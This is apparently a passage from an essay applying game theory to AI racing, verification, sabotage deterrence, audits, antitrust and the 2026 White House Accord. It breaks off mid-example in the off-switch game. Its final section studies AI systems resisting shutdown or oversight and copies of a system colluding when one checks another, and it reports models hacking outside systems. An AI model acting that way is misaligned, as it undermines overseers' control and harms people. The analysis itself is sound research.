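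Because firms will wait only so long, the timing of an agreement matters. Suppose the disaster rate in the example is 0.20 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. For firms at the threshold, pacing is worth 5 times current annual profits and racing is worth 3.3 times. But if two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold, they will pause only if the threshold can catch up with them within about 1.6 years. If the wait is longer, they will race, even though they would have been willing to pace had they started earlier.

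Faster safety research favours restraint in this model, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.12. Firms that keep pace use all of the improvement to go faster, as developers may do in the safety–performance model, but without going above the threshold. Real firms would find this harder, since they don't know where the threshold is and may disagree about it.

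### How late can detection come?

Companies often have more capable models internally than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by supposing that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret. If the delay is L, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

Pacing survives if the delay is short enough, and how short depends on the risk. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 0.3, their formula gives these limits:

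| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| **0.10** | None |
| **0.12** | 6 months |
| **0.15** | 1.3 years |
| **0.20** | 2.9 years |
| **0.25** | 5.5 years |
| **0.30 or more** | Any delay |

Fast detection is most valuable when the danger is real but modest. A firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. Its rival would then find out sooner if the firm stopped holding back, which would make the rival's own restraint easier to sustain.

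In this model, a secret lead raises a firm's later profits but never wins it the race outright. If a secret lead could win the race, as with w in the two-lab example, the permitted delays would be much shorter. The table therefore doesn't show that inspecting every few years is enough.

In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the point where further progress isn't worth the risk even to a firm whose rival has already stopped. Either firm can stop there, confident that the other will see it and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither stops and disaster is certain.

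Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on the same date, but each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until it knows. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. A joint stop is possible if the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. With faster news, the joint stop fails and the firms race to disaster, unless the average delay is below about 0.56. At that speed, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first and count on the other to follow.

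A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse. The exact figures mean little, because disaster in this example arrives after only one unit of time on average, which makes firms willing to stop with very little trust. But parties to a real agreement with a fixed starting date would still be tempted to wait and see.

### Why openness helps here

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In a game that continues, a player can respond to what it sees, and a rival that expects a response has a reason to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022) draw the same contrast in *The IAEA Solution*. They add that the danger in the earlier model depends on teams knowing exactly what they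 must do to outdo each other, and on a slight edge being enough to win everything.

The information that helps rivals hold back is therefore mainly about conduct, while information about who is ahead can make holding back harder. Inspectors may not be able to provide one without the other, because someone who checks that a lab is keeping to a limit on training will probably also learn how good its models are. If the agreement then failed, the labs would go back to racing with better knowledge of how close they were to each other.

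### What inspectors have to catch

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a Fast lab in each round, after which its rival goes Fast for good. In the two-lab example, cheating doesn't pay if

d ≥ (2/3)(1 − δ)/δ.

If δ is 0.9, a 7% chance of detection per round is enough. If δ is 0.6, it takes 44%.

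False alarms raise the minimum d. Suppose both labs are Careful, but each round has a 5% chance that inspectors wrongly accuse one of them and the agreement collapses. With δ at 0.9, d must be at least 16% instead of 7%, because labs have less to lose by cheating on an agreement that may not last. Making inspectors quicker to accuse catches more cheating but also causes more false alarms, so it doesn't always help.

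The agreement determines what inspectors have to look for. To check a limit on computing power, they mostly need to know where the advanced chips are and whether any are missing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. They suggest checking the location of hardware and using AI to help inspect data centres.

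A limit on training is harder to check. The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) raises the possibility that a developer might also spread its training over many sites. And if researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, a limit set before that discovery may no longer prevent the training it was meant to prevent.

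An agreement holds only if the other side can respond before a cheater gains a lead that nobody can undo. Suppose a forbidden training run takes nine months, inspectors visit every three months, and governments need four months to agree on what the inspectors saw and act on it. The response comes within seven months, at least two months before the run ends. If better methods shorten the run to six months, the response can come a month too late, even if the inspectors never miss anything.

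Small violations matter less than large ones, and Stafford and Trager think large-scale cheating would probably be visible because it requires a lot of hiring and buying. They also suggest that room for a little cheating could help by persuading a state that is behind to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse.

### Technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose that the leading state share some of its technology to persuade a state that is behind to give up the race. Their model, from a draft paper, has two states that decide in each period whether to do research. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One of the discoveries is "transformative AI", which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

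Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

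The size of the gap can determine whether the bargain works. If the laggard is very close, it would rather try to win. If it is very far behind, the leader may see no need to give something up in return for the laggard's restraint. In one of the paper's examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the laggard defects, and with a gap of three, the leader does.

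Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach, although a bigger prize usually makes a race worse. In the same example, defeat lowers the loser's payoff by 4 in each period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from a race.

Sharing technology can keep a laggard out of the race when paying it to stay out fails. If the leader sends money, its technological lead keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to race effectively, and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing just before that point, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return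 to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

Stafford and Trager also test the bargain when one side can't check on the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may be able to receive the leader's technology while trying to overtake the leader. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or severe, because secret research then isn't worthwhile. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't insist on one old discovery for each new one, but the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing. Bad luck may still end that deal, because a leader that has made no recent discoveries may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

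Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the US and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

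It is hard to say how much of this the bargain explains. Some non-nuclear states also had the protection of a nuclear ally. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango denies that the US saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint.

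The comparison with AI is also weaker because a reactor is quite distinct from a bomb, whereas the knowledge behind a useful AI system may be most of what a laggard needs to build a dangerous one. The model also includes no special risk of disaster when the leader reaches transformative AI. Under the bargain, the laggard has to drop out of the race and accept that it will lose, while the leader carries on.

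### Threatening sabotage

Racing is a weak punishment if the cheater already has a decisive lead, but sabotage could take that lead away. Suppose a cheater in the two-lab example has a 70% chance of gaining a permanent lead, so the labs could not sustain cooperation however patient they were. If the cheater's rival could sabotage half of such attempts, the chance would fall to 35%, and a discount factor of 0.62 would be enough to sustain it.

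In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system based on such threats. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states would disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence and threaten their survival. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort.

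A threat is credible if the state making it would rather carry it out than let the other side go ahead. A threat of nuclear retaliation is harder to make credible because striking back doesn't undo the attack, whereas sabotage comes before the harm and may prevent it. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival alone had superintelligence. Sabotaging the rival's project has a 70% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 400. Sabotage therefore avoids an expected loss of 70 and adds an expected loss of 40, so the threat is credible. If the chance of war were 20%, the added expected loss would be 80 and the threat would not be credible.

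Hendrycks and Khoja argue that real AI projects are easy enough to disrupt for the threat of attack to deter rivals. Data centres are exposed, security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker also doesn't need to claim responsibility, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who attacks it.

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the US as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the US backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

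Delaney points out that the steps also affect each other. If China expects fierce retaliation, it is less likely to attack, and the US can race. If the US expects China to attack and expects to back down itself, it does better not to race, at least not openly. This resembles the game of chicken. Delaney lists a credible American commitment to severe retaliation as one of the policies to pursue for people who want the US to race. If both countries made such commitments and then tested them, they could end up in a war that neither wanted.

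#### Would it deter anyone?

Even a credible threat may not stop a race. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers an attack. Suppose trying takes resources worth 10 and has a 20% chance of getting past the saboteurs to a prize worth 100. Trying is then worth 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To deter this state, its rivals would have to improve their chances of stopping it or ensure that it would lose more than its programme if it failed.

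Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend resources on defence, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Those are reasons to expect a slower and perhaps safer race, but they don't show that the state would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

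#### Can a rival see in time?

To attack at the right moment, a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and the critic Jason Ross Arnold warns that a sudden advance could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the dangers through talks, inspections and gradual steps. That is a good answer if states would attack anyway. But Delaney estimates a substantial chance that China wouldn't, and in that case encouraging states to plan for sabotage could create a new danger.

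Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, as Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence, along with a credible commitment to respond when somebody crosses it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. But AI systems may move gradually from assisting researchers to replacing them. Delaney describes how the US could add computing power in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

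Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example is limited, though, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while research inside a company could become fully automated without outsiders knowing.

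There may also be too little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months to years, and states could set an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line leaves more time but is harder to justify defending, because a project that crosses it is less obviously a threat to anyone's survival.

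#### Could sabotage lead to war?

Possible attacks range from hacking a training run to missile strikes on data centres to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across a continent. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with milder measures, which would show how seriously they take a project and leave time to negotiate.

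That works only while mild measures are effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney lists policies that would suit them, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres far from important military and civilian sites. But if security is weak enough for a rival to sabotage a project, the rival may also be able to steal the model.

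Threats of sabotage don't remove the need for inspections either. Delaney argues that each side is under pressure to break out first if it isn't confident that its rivals are complying. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to lead to inspections, because a state that fears an attack benefits from being able to prove that it isn't building superintelligence.

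## What can audits, penalties and market rules change?

Whoever sets the rules of a game can change what its players have reason to do. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. In the two-lab example, a regulator only has to make Fast a worse choice for each lab than Careful, and doesn't need to make either lab more public-spirited.

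### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a regulator fines any lab it catches going Fast. Let f be the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The payoffs become:

| | Lab B Careful | Lab B Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A Careful** | 50, 50 | −15, 70 − f |
| **Lab A Fast** | 70 − f, −15 | 20 − f, 20 − f |

As in the earlier discussion of the prisoner's dilemma, both labs being Careful is an equilibrium once f is above 20. Once f is above 35, Careful is dominant, so neither lab needs to trust the other. Between those values the labs are in a stag hunt, so both going Fast is also an equilibrium. With f at 25, a lab should be Careful only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will be. With f at 30, it needs to be only 33% confident.

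If the regulator catches a Fast lab 25% of the time, the fine must exceed 80 for mutual caution to be an equilibrium and 140 for Careful to be dominant. If the regulator also wrongly fines 5% of Careful labs, choosing Fast raises a lab's chance of being fined by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 175 for Careful to be dominant.

A fine of 140 is more than the whole prize, and a lab may be unable to pay it. Suppose the most a regulator can take is the prize. A Fast lab with a Careful rival has an 85% chance of holding the prize at the end, so a 24% chance of losing it is enough to deter the lab. If both labs are Fast, each has only a 40% chance of holding the prize, and the regulator would have to catch a Fast lab 87.5% of the time to make Careful the better choice. A lab that has lost the race or caused a disaster has nothing left to confiscate. A regulator could address this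 by requiring a deposit or insurance before the work starts.

An order to slow down, with no fine, wouldn't deter a lab from going Fast. If the regulator caught the lab early, the lab would be no worse off than if it had been Careful from the start, and if the regulator missed it, the lab would keep its advantage.

### The auditor's incentives

So far we have treated the chance of detection as fixed, but auditors choose how hard to look. Suppose an audit costs a regulator 5 and always exposes a Fast lab, and that exposing one is worth 50 to the regulator. The fine is 140. Lab B is sure to be Careful, so Lab A gains 20 by going Fast if nobody audits it.

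If the regulator expects Lab A to be Careful, an audit is a waste of money. But if the regulator never audits, Lab A goes Fast. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. The regulator audits 14% of the time, which makes the expected fine equal to the 20 that Lab A gains by going Fast. Lab A goes Fast 10% of the time, which makes the expected benefit of an audit equal to its cost.

Doubling the fine in this game doesn't make Lab A more careful. The regulator responds by auditing half as often, and the lab still goes Fast 10% of the time. Halving the cost of an audit reduces that to 5%, because the regulator is then willing to look for rarer violations. If a law obliges the regulator to audit 15% of the time, whatever it expects to find, Lab A will always be Careful. Such a law is another credible commitment, and it needs a budget that the legislature won't cut after a few years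 without violations.

A private auditor has different reasons not to report a violation. Suppose a lab pays its auditor 10 a year and would drop the auditor for reporting one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees the auditor would lose are worth 90. If a hidden violation has a 10% chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed 900 to deter the auditor. If a regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on all labs, an auditor would lose no fees by reporting honestly.

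Customers can also change how firms and regulators behave. Suppose a customer gains 10 from a safe product and loses 30 from an unsafe one. She should buy only if she is more than 75% confident that it is safe. If she can't tell a thorough regulator from a lax one, extra care by the regulator or the firm won't attract her, and she may reasonably buy nothing. If she can tell, firms under a thorough regulator sell more, so a regulator that wants a thriving industry has a reason to be thorough. This gives a government some reason to publish how its inspectors perform. But pressure from customers works only for harms that buyers expect to suffer themselves, so it does little to prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

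### When would regulation suppress useful work?

Penalties can also deter risks that are worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to show when this happens. Developers need a number of rounds of work to win a large prize, and they earn smaller benefits along the way. Safety precautions reduce a developer's earnings in each round. A developer that skips them avoids this loss and works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

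The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better rather than calculate best responses. In a population of 100 developers, some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

When the prize is near and much larger than the benefits along the way, two thresholds matter. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. They therefore do worse than the safe pair if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means

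p > 1 − 1/s.

But copying favours safe conduct only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 reflects the advantage of speed against a slower rival. If an opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe developer that avoids a setback gets three-quarters of the prize on average and a safe one gets a quarter. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers | What spreads by copying | Effect of enforcing safety |
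|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Suppresses useful speed |
| **33% to 78%** | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| **Above 78%** | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

When the prize is far away, developers gain mainly from each round's benefits, and safe conduct spreads much more easily. It can spread even when developers would be better off taking risks. In the main example, each round's benefit is 4 and precautions cost 1. Two safe developers get 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones get 2 each if nobody catches them, so both do better without precautions when the risk of a setback is low. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, and that it needs to know the race's length before choosing its rules.

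However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and counting harm to the public could change the answer. Suppose s is 1.5 and the risk is 20%, a case where the table favours speed. In the time two safe developers need to win one prize, an unsafe pair wins an average of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 prizes and suffers 1.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 setbacks. If the harm to outsiders from each setback were greater than a third of a prize, it would outweigh the extra 0.2 prizes. A regulator that relied on the table would therefore probably allow too much risk.

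Competition can also make firms too slow, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition*, using a model of when firms deploy AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms have such similar systems that either both are safe (a 60% chance) or both are faulty. A firm that deploys a faulty system loses 40. The first to deploy a safe one gains 50, and a firm that waits for the other's result gains 40 if the system is safe. Going first is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 on average, and waiting for the other to go first is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. Each firm therefore wants its rival to deploy first, and both may delay releasing a useful product.

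Suppose the first firm gains 80 and the second only 10. Going first is worth 32 and waiting is worth 6, so both rush, even if a few more months of testing would have found the fault. Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, even though similarity also gives each firm a reason to wait by making its rival's experiment more informative.

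A penalty for early deployment would discourage firms from rushing, but it would worsen the delay when firms are waiting for each other. In that case, a regulator might do better to pay for a trial and publish the results.

### A common rule on speed

These rules all act on precautions or on the date of deployment. Gan models a rule that limits the speed of research directly. In his model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each new level of capability.

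Gan expresses the value of delay as the amount by which one more month would lower the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly catastrophe rates added up over the whole period. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%, because that is what it costs the labs to wait a month for their rewards. A racing lab won't accept the month unless the figure is 8.3%. There are two reasons for the difference:

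- **The hazard externality.** A lab that slows down bears the whole cost of waiting, but two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals. This raises the required figure from 0.25% to 0.75%.
- **The contest for a prize.** A lab that arrives later is less likely to become the commercial leader. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a month's delay costs a lab about 2.5% of what it stands to gain. Since the lab gets only a third of the benefit from slowing down, this adds 7.5 percentage points.

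The main results are:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No contest for a prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research continues at such low shares because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That figure overstates the contest's own effect, because the contest and the externality multiply each other. If Gan removes the externality first, risk falls to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

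#### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. He chose the speed at which safety research lowers the danger to match another judgement from the same example, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. He also assumed the growth in computing power and the size of the prize.

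The 69 months is calculated from those inputs and changes with them. It ranges from 63 to 84 months when racing labs are assumed to take between 9 and 36 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or its risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest would lead labs to choose the assumed 50%. The conclusion that racing labs go faster than they would jointly choose is therefore much firmer than the estimate of how much faster they go.

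The common rule is also best only for the labs. The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

#### Restraint by one lab

If only one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. If the lab instead cuts to 5% or 10%, the improvement is also less than a third of what a common rule at the same level would bring.

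When the labs are nearly level and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the value they would have anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between these two outcomes.

#### Ideal open source

If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's AI, so a lab that slowed down would slow the whole industry, not just itself. In the model, the labs then voluntarily choose the same pace as under the common rule.

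Real releases differ greatly from this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Gan also interprets catastrophe as caused by misaligned AI, but a policy of publishing everything would also have to deal with people who misuse the findings.

#### More safety research

A rule could require more safety work without limiting speed. If every lab had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research, a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%. More productive safety research has a similar effect, with faster racing cancelling between 26% and 34% of the gain.

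The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Labs that spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on capability research have none left to serve customers. They lose nothing by this in the model because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers, but a real company would soon run out of money. Mandatory safety work could therefore reduce risk by more than Gan's figures suggest.

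### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.
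- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

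Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. In the two-lab example, the expected penalty for going Fast is still zero. A voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold in his model either, since each lab would gain by breaking it. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. An agreement without an enforcer depends on labs being able to tell whether their rivals are keeping their word, and they can't do that without the published results.

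Audits could reduce risk even if they don't slow the race. Gan's own figures imply a substantial benefit if audits lead to much more safety work, although nobody knows how much more they will produce. The reporting line to the board could also help, because an independent committee gives staff somewhere else to take a warning that executives dismiss. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

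The Accord could also prepare the way for legislation. Its text allows for the four layers to become laws or regulations later, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". By the time a legislature acted, companies would have audit teams and some evidence of what audits cost and find. A law could then attach penalties to duties the companies had already accepted. Gan points out that such a law would still let each lab choose its own speed unless it limited speed too. The Accord might also make a law less likely. Basu reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the Accord as though the job were done.

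### May competitors agree to slow down?

If governments don't limit speed, the labs could try to agree on a limit themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. Two shops, for example, would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. This prisoner's dilemma benefits their customers, so the law forbids the shops from agreeing to keep prices high. An agreement between labs to be Careful would also let them escape a prisoner's dilemma, but in this case the public may be better off if they do.

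American companies have already faced this problem. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and that Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

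Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions had sued the companies, alleging that an illegal agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, those are the two lawful options, but in Gan's model, restraint by a single lab achieves little.

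Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend under this rule than agreeing on a release date.

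A pact on speed is hard to defend under antitrust law because its main benefit, safety, isn't a benefit to competition. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises this problem and cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which professional engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. The Court rejected their argument. The expert also fears that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer other excuses.

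Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan before companies carry it out. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Earlier in 2026, senators had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

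A limit set by government would avoid much of this legal risk, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with its rivals. It would also bind companies that had refused to join a deal.

### Do the largest companies gain?

Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry", though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same suspicion within the administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

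A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule drives out competitors, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when a company supports one. Suppose two leading labs each have a 44% chance of winning a prize of 100, and three newcomers each have a 4% chance. A new audit requirement costs every lab 5. The newcomers drop out because they expect to win only 4, which is less than the audit costs. The leaders now have a 50% chance each, so each expects 50 − 5 = 45 after paying for the audit, up from 44. Requiring a large deposit against future fines would also keep newcomers out.

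A limit on speed may also protect the leading labs. If it slows every lab equally, each lab's chance of winning stays the same, and a lab that is behind can no longer catch up by working faster.

None of this shows whether such a rule would make AI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied an industry divided among many firms and found that fewer competitors can mean less risk. In Gan's model, two racing labs take 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 months and 75% for three. A rule that keeps newcomers out might therefore reduce the danger while raising prices and leaving more power with a few companies.

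A regulator could avoid some of that cost by exempting projects too small to be dangerous and charging for audits according to a lab's computing power. In the example with five labs, if the leaders paid 11 each and the newcomers 1 each, the total would still be 25, but the newcomers would stay in and the leaders would expect 33 instead of 45. If the leaders still supported the rule, it would be harder to accuse them of wanting it only to keep competitors out.

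## What changes when the AI system is itself a player?

So far the players have been companies, states and regulators, which build or inspect AI systems. An AI system becomes a player itself when its behaviour depends on how it expects people to respond. People then have to take this into account when they choose their tests, off switches and promises.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe when an AI system could come into dangerous conflict with people. The system must have goals that conflict with people's, be able to anticipate other agents' decisions and plan around them, and be powerful enough that people can't reliably control it. They say GPT-4 doesn't meet these conditions because people could turn it off instantly.

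Calling a system a player can also overstate how strategic its behaviour is. The cleaning robot that learned to tip out dirt and collect it again wasn't anticipating anyone's response, so game theory doesn't help in that case, and the remedy is a better reward.

A payoff table also assumes that a player ranks outcomes consistently, which a language model may not do. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. Picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, rated from 0 to 10. Another version replaces shutdown with human oversight. A model with a consistent dislike of shutdown would pick 3 when the shutdown was short and stop picking it beyond some length. If its choices switched back and forth as the length increased, we couldn't give shutdown a fixed payoff. Even a consistent model might choose differently if the shutdown were real.

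The number of players can also be unclear. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of a system with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. If so, developers who use one copy to check another could be asking a player to check itself.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI system would let a person turn it off. In their game, a robot moves first and can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure whether that means taking the action.

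Suppose the action is worth +50 to the person with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

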